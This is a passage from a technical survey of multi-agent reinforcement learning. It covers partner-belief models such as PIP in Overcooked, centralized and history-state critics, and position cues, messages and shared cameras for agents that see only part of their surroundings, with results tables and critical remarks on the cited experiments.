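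The prior depends only on distance and elapsed time, so it can include cells that the cook can see are empty. The joint update that Zhang and colleagues tested rules those cells out. PIP's network has to learn to do so from the true positions in its training data.

The belief network sends the policy a message containing a summary of its memory and a measure of how uncertain the location belief is. The policy adds this message to its own memory before choosing an action. At the start of training, the message is all zeros, so the cook begins as an ordinary recurrent agent and learns to use the message only if doing so raises the reward. The reward does not change the belief network.

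The location predictions were more accurate than those of several simple rules, including one that assumed the partner kept moving in the same direction. The advantage was clearest just after a moving partner had disappeared.

### PIP's scores with unfamiliar partners

The researchers tested each cook with 12 partners it had not trained with. Training had rewarded or penalised these partners for particular activities, such as washing plates or fetching rice, so they tended to do different jobs. The table gives average scores and standard errors. GAMMA and GOAT also train with generated partners. GAMMA draws them at random, while GOAT searches for partners that work well with copies of themselves but badly with the learning cook. ERS trains with altered versions of existing partners.

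| Layout | PIP | Best rival | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 ± 12.2 | 165.5 ± 10.6 (GOAT) | 163.3 ± 10.6 |
| Hallway | 78.1 ± 5.3 | 61.5 ± 5.1 (GOAT) | 57.7 ± 3.3 |
| Forced-Coord | 25.4 ± 8.9 | 24.0 ± 4.3 (ERS) | 19.8 ± 5.3 |
| Ring | 125.8 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 5.9 (GOAT) | 48.5 ± 5.6 |

PIP scored 50% more than the best competing method in Open and 63% more in Ring. In Ring, the cooks walk around a central block that often hides them from each other. A partner that disappears can only continue along the corridor or turn back, so its position is relatively easy to predict. In Forced-Coord, the cooks work in separate areas and have to hand items over, and PIP's small lead is well within the error.

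PIP also scored highest in two other environments. In an Overcooked kitchen with a five-by-five window, like Cook A's, it scored 402 against GAMMA's 350. In a mining game from Melting Pot, it scored 214 against 171.

The researchers removed the parts of PIP one at a time in Open to find out which ones mattered. With all of them removed, the method is GAMMA.

| Student trained by a teacher | Behaviour belief | Location belief | Score |
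|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 163.3 ± 10.6 |
| yes | no | no | 181.6 ± 9.1 |
| no | yes | yes | 183.1 ± 12.3 |
| yes | yes | no | 211.0 ± 8.5 |
| yes | no | yes | 213.2 ± 5.2 |
| yes | yes | yes | 249.0 ± 12.2 |

Adding both beliefs raised the score by about 20 points with the ordinary partner generator, not much more than the uncertainty in the comparison, and by 67 points with the improved generator. This is plausibly because learning to tell partners apart helps more when the training partners really differ, as Mon-Williams and colleagues found with recurrent agents in Overcooked. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the standard errors appear to reflect variation among partners and episodes, not among training runs.

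Performance also depends on how the predictions connect to the policy. When the researchers made GAMMA's own policy network predict the partner's current action and future positions, its score fell from 163.3 to 88.7. PIP, which uses belief networks for prediction, scored 183.1 with the same partner generator. The prediction targets were not identical, but one likely reason for the difference is that training for prediction and training for reward interfered with each other in GAMMA's shared memory, while PIP used a separate memory for each. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their separate encoders outperformed a shared one.

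For a comparison in the appendices, the researchers repeated the entire training process with nothing hidden and tested the resulting cook with the same 12 partners, which still had small windows. PIP scored 256.2 ± 15.1, barely more than its 249.0 with a local view. This small difference does not establish that PIP recovered nearly everything the small window hides, because the comparison covers only Open, the layout where the least is hidden. The full-view cook had also trained with partners that could see everything, while its test partners sometimes had to search or wait. This mismatch may explain why GAMMA and GOAT did worse with a full view, falling to 143.3 and 103.0. A better upper bound would come from giving only the learning cook a full view and keeping its training partners' windows small, preferably in Ring.

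In one study, 66 people each played a two-minute game with each of three agents, PIP, GOAT and GAMMA, in random order and without knowing which was which. They also saw only the area around their own character. They scored 476 points on average with PIP, 370 with GOAT and 356 with GAMMA, and 48 of the 66 preferred PIP. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated PIP's predictability at 4.8, against 3.1 and 3.3 for the other two. Their preference can't be attributed to PIP's beliefs alone, because nobody played with a version that lacked only the beliefs.

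### Switching off the belief message

The researchers tested the beliefs more directly by setting the message to zero in the trained cook, leaving its observations and ordinary memory intact. They measured how much this changed the cook's choice of actions, and how the change varied with the time the partner had been out of view. The change was small while the partner was visible, grew after the partner disappeared and shrank again after a long absence.

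While B is in view, the message mostly repeats what A's window already shows. Once B disappears, the window no longer contains that information, but the last sighting still limits where B can be. On an open floor, B can be in any of 5 cells after one step, 61 after five and 221 after ten. In a small kitchen, B could soon be almost anywhere, and it may have finished one errand and started another. The message then depends less and less on the last sighting, so it helps A less in choosing an action. A also receives the belief's uncertainty and can learn to rely less on the prediction as that uncertainty grows.

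The researchers divided the 12 partners into four groups by how long they were out of view. The cook scored higher with the message than without it in every group, and the difference was largest for the partners that were hidden most. With these partners, the message adds information to the window on more steps. This larger difference is compatible with the fading influence if these partners tend to disappear for many short periods, so that the last sighting is usually recent.

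The test has two weaknesses. First, each group contains only three partners, which may also differ in ways other than how often they are hidden. Second, an artificial value may disrupt the policy as well as remove information, as with Sun and colleagues' concept slots. Using a message from another episode with the same time since the last sighting instead would separate these two effects better, because the policy would receive a familiar kind of input with the wrong content.

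### Goals, or only positions and actions?

Among these methods, only Self Other-Modeling estimates a goal as such.

| Method | What it estimates or predicts | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Self Other-Modeling | one goal from a fixed list | as long as the goal lasts |
| LIAM | the other agent's observation and action | the current step |
| Contrastive agent modelling | which stretches belong to the same episode | the whole episode |
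| MA2E | teammates' observations and actions | the last few steps |
| State modelling | selected features of teammates' observations | the current step |
| Generalised intention modelling | actions, observations, states and the agent's own reward | up to ten steps ahead |
| PIP | the mix of future actions, and rough positions | positions up to 20 steps ahead, actions to the end of the episode |

A network may still have to work out the goal in order to predict something else. If $g$ is B's goal and $y$ is the prediction target, then

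$$P(y \mid h_A) = \sum_g P(y \mid g, h_A)\, P(g \mid h_A).$$

If $y$ has the same distribution under every goal, a network can predict it equally well without information about the goal. If the distribution differs, that information reduces the error. In the example where two routes share four steps to the left, suppose the onions are then five steps up and the dishes five steps down. On the shared stretch, B's current action is "left" on either errand, so identifying the errand does not reduce LIAM's action loss there. The loss can still train the encoder to retain an earlier clue until the fork, where it helps predict B's action. PIP's short-term target differs between the errands from the start, at 56% "left" and 44% "up" for onions, and 56% "left" and 44% "down" for dishes. A network that cannot distinguish the errands does best by predicting 56% "left", 22% "up" and 22% "down".

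Some knowledge of B's goal thus helps in predicting PIP's targets, and the predicted locations may be almost as useful to A as the goal itself. If PIP predicts that B will be at the onions in ten steps, A can usually infer that it should fetch the dish. The prediction is less useful if the onions and dishes are next to each other, because two-by-two cells may be too coarse to separate them. It also gives A little information about whether B would switch to the dishes if A took the last onion.

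PIP's evaluation measures how well the network predicts the partner's positions and actions, but not whether it represents the partner's goal. The same is true of its Overcooked test, even though the kitchen has three recipes and a cook has to work out which one its partner is making. The probe in the work on generalised intention modelling identified which opponent policy the agent was facing, not the opponent's goal at that moment.

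One could test PIP directly by training a linear probe to identify B's errand from the belief network's memory while B is hidden and has not yet reached the fork. A second probe would receive only the network's predictions of positions and actions. If the first probe were more accurate, the memory would contain information about the errand that is harder to read from those predictions or missing from them. Swapping belief messages between matched episodes, as with whole memories, would then test whether A acts on that information.

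## Using the full state during training only

LIAM and PIP use privileged information as a prediction target. More often, researchers give it to the critic, which receives Cook B's position, the recipe and everything else outside Cook A's window at every training step.

### How the critic trains the policy

Let $V_t$ be the critic's estimate, at step $t$, of the reward still to come. In the simplest version, training repeats four steps.

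1. The cooks play with their current policies, and the simulator records the full state along with every observation, action and reward.
2. For each action, the critic estimates the reward still to come before the action and after it.
3. These estimates give the advantage, $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$. If it is positive, training makes A more likely to repeat the action after the same history. If it is negative, training makes A less likely to do so.
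4. Training also adjusts the critic, so that $V_t$ moves closer to $r_t + \gamma V_{t+1}$.

Suppose the pot needs one more onion, and B picks one up out of A's sight. If A also sets off for the onions, a critic with the full state can lower its estimate of the expected return at once. A critic limited to A's history lacks the information to do so until A has made the wasted trip and found the pot full. The state also has a fixed size, unlike a history, which grows with every step.

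For these reasons, researchers expected critics with global information to improve coordination and stabilize training. Some results support this, including *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a team of drones to carry a load on cables. Drones trained with a global critic learned to control the load's position and orientation. When the critic was limited to the drones' own observations, training never reached the same performance and collapsed at the end.

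### Critics based on history, state or both

The full state of the kitchen includes the recipe but not whether A has read it, which may affect A's next action. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) examines the consequences for four kinds of critic.

| Critic | Estimate | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Local history | $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$ | one agent's history and action |
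| Joint history | $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ | all agents' histories and actions |
| State | $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ | the state and all agents' actions |
| History-state | $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ | all agents' histories and actions, and the state |

Each estimates the team's future reward, and each can serve as the $Q$ that multiplies $\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ in the policy update.

The three critics that use histories are consistent with each other:

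$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big], \qquad Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \mathbf{h})\, Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}).$$

Over many episodes, the update for a given local history averages over everything the agent cannot see. All three critics therefore push the policy in the same direction on average. The state critic would do so too if

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_s P(s \mid \mathbf{h})\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}),$$

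but this does not hold in general. Two histories can make the same states likely and still lead the agents to behave differently afterwards. Their true values then differ, while the right-hand side is the same for both.

A state critic that learns from complete episodes ends up with an average over histories,

$$V(s) = \sum_{\mathbf{h}} \rho(\mathbf{h} \mid s)\, V(\mathbf{h}, s),$$

where $\rho(\mathbf{h} \mid s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ on which the agents have history $\mathbf{h}$. It gives the same estimate for an agent that has found out what it needs and for one that is about to guess.

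### When looking seems to be a waste

Suppose B is in one of two rooms with equal probability. A earns 10 points for joining B and nothing for entering the wrong room. Before choosing, A can look for B, which deducts 1 point. A's expected score is $10 - 1 = 9$ if it looks and 5 if it guesses, so looking raises the expected score by 4 points.

Under its current policy, A looks half the time. When A chooses a room, the state contains B's location but not whether A looked. The state-only critic therefore averages the two cases and values the choice at $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$ points, whether or not A looked.

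| | Critic with A's history | State-only critic |
|---|---|---|
| A looks first | $-1 + 10 = 9$ | $-1 + 7.5 = 6.5$ |
| A does not look | $5$ | $7.5$ |
| Apparent gain from looking | $+4$ | $-1$ |

Training with the state-only critic makes A look less often. As it does, the critic's estimate for the choice falls towards 5, but the estimate is the same whether or not A looked, so looking still appears to lose a point. A ends up always guessing. The problem would disappear if the state contained a trace of the look, for instance if A were still standing in the doorway.

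The error also depends on how much training relies on the critic. Many implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which blends the critic's estimates with the rewards that followed. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the actual rewards get. In this example, the apparent gain from looking is $5\lambda - 1$. At $\lambda = 0$ this is the 1-point loss shown in the table, but at $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, it is a gain of 3.75, close to the true 4.

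This correction weakens as the delay between looking and choosing grows. If A makes its choice $k$ steps after looking, with no discounting and no other rewards in between, the apparent gain is $5\lambda^k - 1$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the gain becomes negative again when $k$ reaches 32. A state-only critic is therefore most harmful when an agent has to remember something for a long time before using it.

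### Bias and variance

An update is biased if it points in the wrong direction on average. Its variance is how much it changes from one sample to the next. Assuming that every critic has learned its values accurately, Lyu and colleagues prove the following:

- Local-history and joint-history critics give the same update on average, but the joint-history critic's updates vary at least as much.
- A state-only critic can give biased updates. If its values happen to be unbiased, its updates vary at least as much as the joint-history critic's.
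- A history-state critic gives unbiased updates, which also vary at least as much as the joint-history critic's.

Giving the critic the state as well as the history increases the variance of its estimates, because the actor cannot condition on the state. If A enters the left room without looking, a history critic always estimates 5 points. A history-state critic estimates 10 or 0, depending on where B is. The average is the same, but the variance is 25 instead of 0.

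The first result means that even a perfect joint-history critic does not solve coordination problems by itself. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first, they earn 11 points, but if one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 30. The third action is safer and earns them 5 if both choose it. A joint critic can represent the 11 points exactly, but each agent's update depends on an action's average return over the partner's choices, and the first action's average is poor as long as the partner chooses at random. In 50 runs with each type of critic, the agents typically settled on the third action.

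Lyu and colleagues illustrate the bias of state-only critics with Dec-Tiger, a standard problem in which two agents face two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Each time the agents listen, the team loses 2 points and each agent gets a clue that is correct 85% of the time. In the example, both agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. This policy is worth −16.175 points, with −4 from listening and −12.175 from opening the doors. The state-only critic's estimate is −18.175. The state does not record how often the agents have listened, and they listen on two of the three steps in each episode. The estimate is therefore the value the policy would have if each listen led to another with a probability of 2/3, which makes three listens on average instead of two.

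The error can be much larger. After both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, listening once more is worth about 18 points, because they will almost certainly open the safe door together. (The paper's figure, 19.93, leaves out the cost of that extra listen.) The state-only estimate is still −18.175.

The paper also reports that the policy update's component for opening a door changes sign, from −0.319 with a history critic to 1.665 with a state critic. This appears to be a mistake. Opening a door ends the episode, so both critics should give the same average, and the paper's own probabilities and rewards give about −0.32 for both. The updates still differ for listening, so the example supports the theorem.

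### Experiments with learned critics

In practice, critics are not perfectly accurate. Lyu and colleagues point out that the local-history critic, whose updates vary least in theory, has the hardest values to learn. Giving the critic the full state makes learning easier, which can outweigh the extra variance.

They compared the critics on a range of tasks, mostly with 20 training runs per method. In Predator and Prey, the history-state critic did better than critics with only the state or only histories, especially late in training. The state-only critic's learning curve suggested that its bias kept the agents from reaching a good policy.

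Lyu and colleagues make a similar argument for Box Pushing and Cleaner, where agents on a grid see only the cells around them. To act well, an agent has to estimate where its teammates are or which way they have gone. Unlike a state-only critic, a history-state critic can give proper credit for gathering this information, and it still has the state to make its values easier to learn.

Variance also hurt learning in Cleaner, where agents earn rewards for reaching new parts of a maze and so should split up between its two paths. With a joint-history critic, both agents took the longer path, and agents with local-history critics did better. In Dec-Tiger, agents with a joint-history critic stopped listening altogether and opened a prearranged door on the first step, which averages −15 points. Agents with local-history critics again did better. Even with an unbiased critic, then, agents may not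 learn to gather information if the updates are too noisy for them to learn to coordinate on what they find.

A biased critic sometimes helps. In Move Box, two agents must work together to push a box to either a near target worth 10 points or a far one worth 100. Agents trained with either type of history critic settled for the near target, while those trained with the state-only critic reached the far one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the bias happened to push the agents out of a poor solution. They found no significant difference between critics on most of the tasks, and they recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task.

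*Cross-Modal Navigation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a critic of this kind. The critic receives the agents' joint history, their predicted beliefs and the full state, including the target locations, while the deployed agents act on local information.

### Selecting what the critic sees

A critic can also have too much input. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, studied MAPPO, a multi-agent version of the widely used learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In StarCraft, they gave its critic both global information and each agent's own observation, either in full or with redundant features removed. They also tested IPPO, whose critic receives only local information. The table gives median win rates over six training runs.

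| Battle | MAPPO, redundant features removed | MAPPO, full input | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units against 6 | 89.1% | 88.3% | 87.5% |
| 8 units against 9 | 84.4% | 63.3% | 82.8% |
| 27 units against 30 | 93.8% | 85.9% | 69.5% |

In the largest battle, global information helped, and removing redundant features helped further. Removing them lost no information, so the further gain probably came from making the critic's task easier. The results for 8 units against 9 are less certain because they varied greatly between runs. On most other maps, the three versions performed about equally well. With less training, the full input did better in a battle of 10 units against 11, with a win rate of 89.1% compared with 81.2%.

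Global input mattered more in Hanabi as the number of players grew. With two players, MAPPO averaged 23.89 points and IPPO 24.00. With five, MAPPO averaged 23.04 and IPPO 20.75.

*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that a critic can use any signal that depends on the state, not just the full state, without biasing the policy's updates. It proposes two ways to choose signals. One tests for statistical dependence before training, and the other measures after training how much a signal improved the critic's predictions. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state. When training Cook A, the critic might need only B's position and the recipe, not the contents of every shelf.

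*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) explains why the state can help a critic that already has a summary of the history. An agent's memory may represent two histories identically, even though those histories make different states likely. A critic that receives only this memory cannot distinguish them. For a simplified type of critic, the paper proves that adding the state removes the error terms that this confusion causes.

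### Where a state-only critic is good enough

State-only critics became popular because they often work. When Lyu and colleagues tested several critics with the older COMA algorithm on StarCraft battles, the state-based ones did best in most scenarios. In these battles, units beyond an agent's sight range rarely affect what it should do, so remembering earlier observations adds little and averaging over histories does little harm. Amato notes that policies that use only the latest observation can be optimal in some simpler problems.

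A task can also hide much of the state from agents without requiring memory. If two agents have to meet on a grid but cannot see each other, they can both go to the centre and wait. Conversely, agents in Box Pushing and Cleaner have local views much like those in StarCraft, but they need to keep track of their teammates. So whether a state-only critic is suitable depends less on the size of an agent's view than on whether the agent has to find something out and remember it.

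In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) varied how much information was hidden. They trained a camera-equipped drone to catch another drone within ten seconds. The target followed one of four flight patterns. The critic received the pattern as part of the state, while the pursuer relied on its camera and memory.

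Their new critic receives the state and the policy's own memory $m$. The policy chooses actions from $m$ alone, so nothing else in the history can affect what the agent does next. Together, $s$ and $m$ therefore predict future reward as well as the state and the entire history do:

$$V(s, m) = V(s, h).$$

The critic therefore doesn't need a separate recurrent network. Over 20 training runs, the new critic learned faster and did better than a history-state critic with its own recurrent network. The state-only critic did about as well as the new one in an open arena and slightly worse when a wall could hide the target. Training used $\lambda = 0.95$, so the calculation for the looking example would also suggest a small effect for information the drone soon uses.

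This method does not directly cover a target that is itself learning and has a memory. In the kitchen, B's next action depends on B's memory as well as the state, so the critic would need the state and both cooks' memories.

*TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues, 2026) limits when the policy learns from global estimates. Its critic makes one estimate from the full state and another from what the agent can currently see. If both indicate that an action turned out better than expected, or both indicate that it turned out worse, the policy learns from the local estimate. If they disagree, the method mixes in the global estimate.

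They tested this in a task where agents search for targets with short-range sensors. TANDEM scored 3.70 in a small version and 6.91 in a larger one, against 2.63 and 5.48 for MAPPO. A version that always used the local estimate scored 3.81 and 7.14, not significantly different from the full method, so mixing in global estimates did not produce the advantage over MAPPO in this task. The state still contributed, because it helped set the values that the local estimate learned to predict. In a firefighting task where agents came and went, using only local estimates reduced the score from 290.1 to 272.6. Each method had only one training run, so these differences may partly reflect chance.

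### What the deployed agent gains

The critic affects A only by changing its policy, which responds the same way to every situation that gives A the same history. Suppose B disappears to the left and is equally likely to be fetching an onion or a dish. In half of the training episodes, a critic with the full state assigns a higher value to A fetching the dish, and in the other half to A fetching the onion. A cannot tell these episodes apart, so it learns whichever action is better on average.

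If A's history contains a clue, A can learn to use it. If B is after onions in 80% of the episodes where A sees it make a certain turn, the critic's estimates are higher for the dish in most of those episodes. Access to the state may help A learn this connection sooner, but it cannot raise the 80%, because that limit comes from what A observes.

The critic also supplies only one number for each action, without the reason the action was good, whereas LIAM's training data include what B saw and did. A's network may learn to represent B's errand if that improves A's reward, but it may instead learn a fixed behaviour, as Matiisen and colleagues' landmark-covering agents did even though their critic received every agent's observations and actions.

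A critic that receives histories as well as the state can at least properly credit A for checking the recipe or going to see where B went. Once deployed, A still has to gather this information itself, unless something supplies it while A acts.

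## Supplying positions and shared state while agents act

A designer can leave Cook A's window small and still send A other information at every step, such as coordinates, a map, the picture from a ceiling camera or a message from Cook B. Unlike a critic with the full state, these cues raise the limit on what A can infer. If $H$ is A's history, $C$ the cue and $G$ B's goal, then

$$I(G; H, C) = I(G; H) + I(G; C \mid H).$$

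The last term is the information about B's goal that the cue adds to A's own history. It cannot be negative, but it can be zero, even when the cue gives B's exact position.

### What each cue can repair

When agent A observes only a small area around itself, it is harder for A to infer B's goal because A may miss B's actions and may not know what is around B or what B believes. The table sorts five cues by which of these three kinds of information they can provide.

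| Cue given to A | B's unseen actions | B's unknown surroundings | Doubt about B's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own world position | no | only if A already knows the layout | no |
| B's position relative to A | movements, but not what B picks up | no | no |
| B's world position | movements, but not what B picks up | only if A already knows the layout | no |
| A live map or camera picture that both cooks receive | yes, wherever it shows B | yes | largely |
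| B's observations | mostly | yes, near B | largely, if A has them from the start |

In a kitchen where it has trained, A can use its own position to work out which stations lie just outside its window, but in an unfamiliar kitchen the coordinates $(3,4)$ give it little information about what is nearby. If A doesn't know its own position and heading, it can't use B's world position to work out which way to walk to B.

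A live picture sent to both cooks shows A the stations. If A knows that B gets the same picture, A also knows that B can see them. A map that only A receives leaves A unsure what B believes. Sending B's observations to A removes most of this doubt, but A needs the whole sequence, because B's current view does not show whether B passed the recipe indicator twenty steps ago.

A sixth cue, B's stated goal, makes the inference unnecessary until B starts another task. A still cannot tell from it what B would do if A took the last onion. When agents have separate rewards, the stated goal may also be deliberately false.

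The value of one cue often depends on another. In the earlier example, A could infer B's goal from B's turn only if A knew which side the onions were on. Knowing the layout without seeing the turn doesn't help either, so A needs both a track of B's position and a map. (Over a longer game, A might be able to infer the layout from the track alone, because a soup takes three trips for onions and one for a dish.) With both, A can also work out which cells B's window has covered, and so whether B could know that someone swapped the stations.

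If A has both the track and the map, removing either one makes A lose everything it had learned about B's goal. Experiments that remove one cue at a time can therefore make either cue look decisive.

### Following a person through a house

Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat 3.0*, tested a position cue in simulated homes. A robot has to find a simulated person in an unfamiliar house, then follow one to two metres away while facing them. The person walks the shortest route to one randomly chosen point after another. The robot has a depth camera on its arm, a detector that reports whether the person is in the picture, and a "humanoid GPS". This GPS gives the person's distance and direction relative to the robot, rather than world coordinates, and works at all times, even through walls.

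A recurrent policy with all of these sensors found the person in 97% of episodes. Among the versions with a sensor missing, the one without the humanoid GPS had the lowest finding success and the lowest path efficiency, which is

$$S \cdot \frac{l}{\max(l, p)}.$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the robot finds the person and 0 if not, $p$ is the number of steps the robot takes, and $l$ is the number an oracle that knew the map and the person's entire route would need. Without the sensor, path efficiency was 0.34. A planning program with a map and the person's current location reached 0.97.

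*Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (Scofano, Sampieri and colleagues, 2024) lists the results without the sensor next to those of its method. In the table, "followed" is the share of available time in which the robot kept the right distance and faced the person.

| Robot | Found the person | Followed | Episodes ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a map and the person's location | 100% | 51% | 52% |
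| Learned policy with all sensors | 97% | 44% | 51% |
| Learned policy without the humanoid GPS | 76% | 29% | 48% |
| Scofano and colleagues, person's path supplied | 92% | 44% | 61% |
| Scofano and colleagues, person's path inferred | 91% | 39% | 57% |

The humanoid GPS matters most before the robot has found the person, when its cameras show nothing relevant. Once the robot is close, it relies more on its cameras to avoid collisions. Versions without an arm camera tended to collide more and follow the person less. The robot without the GPS had slightly fewer collisions than the one with all sensors, but probably only because it spent less time near the person.

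The 21-point difference in finding success is good evidence that a position cue helps an agent find someone, but little evidence that it helps the agent infer that person's intentions. To follow well, the robot has to anticipate the person's next few steps, but it doesn't need to know which room they are heading for.

Puig and colleagues also tested a task closer to the kitchen, in which the robot and a simulated person have to move two objects to new places. The robot knows where both objects start and where they should go, so the person's movements could reveal which object they are after. Yet when most of the robot's partners were unfamiliar, removing the humanoid GPS lowered the success rate only from about 72% to 69%, and each figure had a spread of about 7 points.

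The effect may be small because some partners had fixed habits, such as always moving the same object, and because the robot's camera could sometimes show that an object had already gone. The policy may also have failed to learn the connection between the partner's position and its goal. When 30 people played the partner's part, every episode succeeded, partly because they worked out what the robot was trying to do and changed their own plans, which left the robot with less to infer.

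### Inferring the position or asking for it

A robot in a real home would rarely have a sensor that locates people through walls. Scofano and colleagues therefore use the person's position only in training. In the first stage, a network $\mu$ encodes the person's last $N$ positions, $e$, in world coordinates, and the policy $\pi$ uses this encoding along with the robot's current observation $x_t$ and its previous action:

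$$z_t = \mu(e_{t-N:t-1}), \qquad a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z_t).$$

In the second stage, they freeze the policy and train another network, $\psi$, to reproduce the encoding from the robot's own recent observations and actions:

$$\hat z_t = \psi(x_{t-N:t-1}, a_{t-N:t-1}).$$

The deployed robot uses $\hat z_t$ in place of $z_t$, so it has no source of information that the ordinary policy without the humanoid GPS lacks, since both have a memory. Yet it found the person in 91% of episodes, compared with 76% for the ordinary policy, and its path efficiency was 0.45 compared with 0.34. So most of the 21-point loss from removing the sensor came from the ordinary policy's failure to learn how to use its remaining observations, rather than from missing information.

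It is less clear that the encoding tracks the person's position. When Scofano and colleagues updated it only once every hundred steps, long enough for the person to cross the house, the robot still found the person in 85% of episodes and followed slightly better than before (43%). An encoding that old cannot contain the person's current position. The encodings did group by whether the robot was searching, approaching, following or had just lost sight of the person, but these are stages of the robot's own task, not facts about where the person is going.

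The choice of coordinates made a large difference, but the better choice differed between the two stages. When the robot was given the true information, relative coordinates were better, because the person's world position does not show the robot which way to go. But when the robot had to infer the cue, a version that tried to reproduce the relative reading found the person in only 57% of episodes. Unlike the person's own path, the relative reading changes whenever the robot moves. It also measures distance straight through any wall the person has gone behind. Both properties make it hard to reconstruct from a camera's view.

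In *Robots Ask the Way*, Sacco, Scofano and colleagues (2026) added other residents to the house, whom the robot can ask about the target person. When the robot approaches and faces a resident, it receives a message with five parts: whether the resident has seen the target, how long ago, where, in which direction the target was heading, and the resident's own recent path. The coordinates are relative to the resident, so the robot has to relate them to its own position.

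Adding these messages to the policy's input did not help. The robot found the target in 70% of episodes with the messages and 71% without them. It completed the whole task, which included following the target for a set time, in 14% of episodes in both cases. Sacco and colleagues then trained a separate network on 2.4 million recorded messages to estimate the target's current position. With this estimate as an input, the robot found the target in 78% of episodes and completed the task in 24%. Giving policies without the estimate the same amount of extra training raised completion only to 16%. The messages contained useful information, but the policy could use it only after another network converted it into a position.

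Sacco and colleagues also blanked out parts of the message in the trained system.

| Part removed | Found the target | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 24% |
| Whether the resident has seen the target | 73% | 19% |
| Time since the sighting | 77% | 19% |
| Place of the sighting | 77% | 20% |
| Direction the target was heading | 76% | 22% |
| The resident's own path | 78% | 18% |

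With 400 episodes per evaluation, each completion figure has a standard error of about two points, so the ranking of the message's parts is uncertain. The direction of travel is the part closest to a clue about the target's goal, and removing it had the smallest effect on completion. The resident's own path may help because, if the resident did not meet the target along it, the target is probably elsewhere.

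### Persistent coordinates, range and images

The humanoid GPS covers the whole house, works through walls and never loses the person. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) partly separated such advantages in a three-dimensional version of the social game Among Us, built in Minecraft. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters, who try to kill the others without witnesses. The others do chores and hold votes to expel suspects. All players are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and follow written instructions instead of learning from reward.

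The researchers varied the information the imposters received. "Lasting" coordinates include the last known positions of players who have gone out of view. GPT-4.1-mini controlled every player in these games.

| What the imposters received | Games | Kills per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and lasting coordinates, up to 96 blocks away (the whole map) | 5 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Images and lasting coordinates, up to 36 blocks away | 5 | 2.0 | 0 |
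| Lasting coordinates up to 96 blocks away, no images | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Images and coordinates of players currently in view, up to 36 blocks away | 5 | 0.0 | 0 |

In the last condition, imposters rarely had a target in view, and when they did, the target often turned a corner before they reached it. Without a last known position to walk to, they went back to exploring. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, had the same difficulty, and its kills fell from 3.4 per game with images and whole-map coordinates to none with the egocentric view, again over five games per condition.

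Moving from the last condition to the second restored two kills per game, but the gain can't be credited to persistent coordinates alone, because the coordinates also began to cover players behind the imposter and players hidden by walls. The low score without images is partly due to the agents' design, which requires them to check an image for witnesses and confirm the target before they attack.

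Five games per condition is also very few. The first two conditions produced two wins, both in the first, but that split would occur 22% of the time even if range made no difference. The kills are more informative, with totals of 15, 10, 1 and 0 in the four conditions.

These results are evidence only about spatial tracking. An imposter needs to know where its victim is, but the experiment does not measure whether it can tell where the victim is going or why. The pattern resembles the kitchen example in that coordinates were nearly useless without images, and images were useless without lasting coordinates.

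### Shared cameras and shared plans

A shared camera can show an agent both its partner's movements and the partner's surroundings. In *MAWAM*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested one with teams of simulated robot arms. Each arm has its own camera, and the shared camera shows the whole workspace. A single model generates all the arms' actions together, along with predictions of what their cameras will see next. They trained and tested the system with and without the shared camera, using 100 test episodes per task.

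| Task | With the shared camera | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lift Barrier | 100% | 96% |
| Camera Alignment | 100% | 96% |
| Two Robots Stack Cube | 93% | 95% |
| Place Food | 78% | 62% |

In Place Food, one arm holds a lid open while the other puts the meat in place, and only the shared camera shows both objects. The other three tasks changed by no more than four points, which is close to what chance could produce. A shared view therefore seems to help when it shows a relationship that the private views don't show. The test may understate how much a shared camera would help independent agents, because the model could still combine the private views of all the arms.

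Fan and colleagues also cut the connections between the arms inside the model. Each arm kept its own view and the shared camera view but lost access to its teammates' views, states and planned actions. Success fell from 95% to 39% in a relay where four arms pass a shoe along a line, from 100% to 83% in a handover between two arms, and from 78% to 54% in Place Food. The shared camera view was evidently not enough to coordinate the handovers.

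To test timing, the researchers also held one arm still for 16 steps just after it released the shoe in the relay. In the connected system, the arm due to pick up the shoe delayed its start by a median of 12 steps, and the team succeeded in 99% of episodes. With the connections cut, the median delay was 6 steps and the success rate was 44%.

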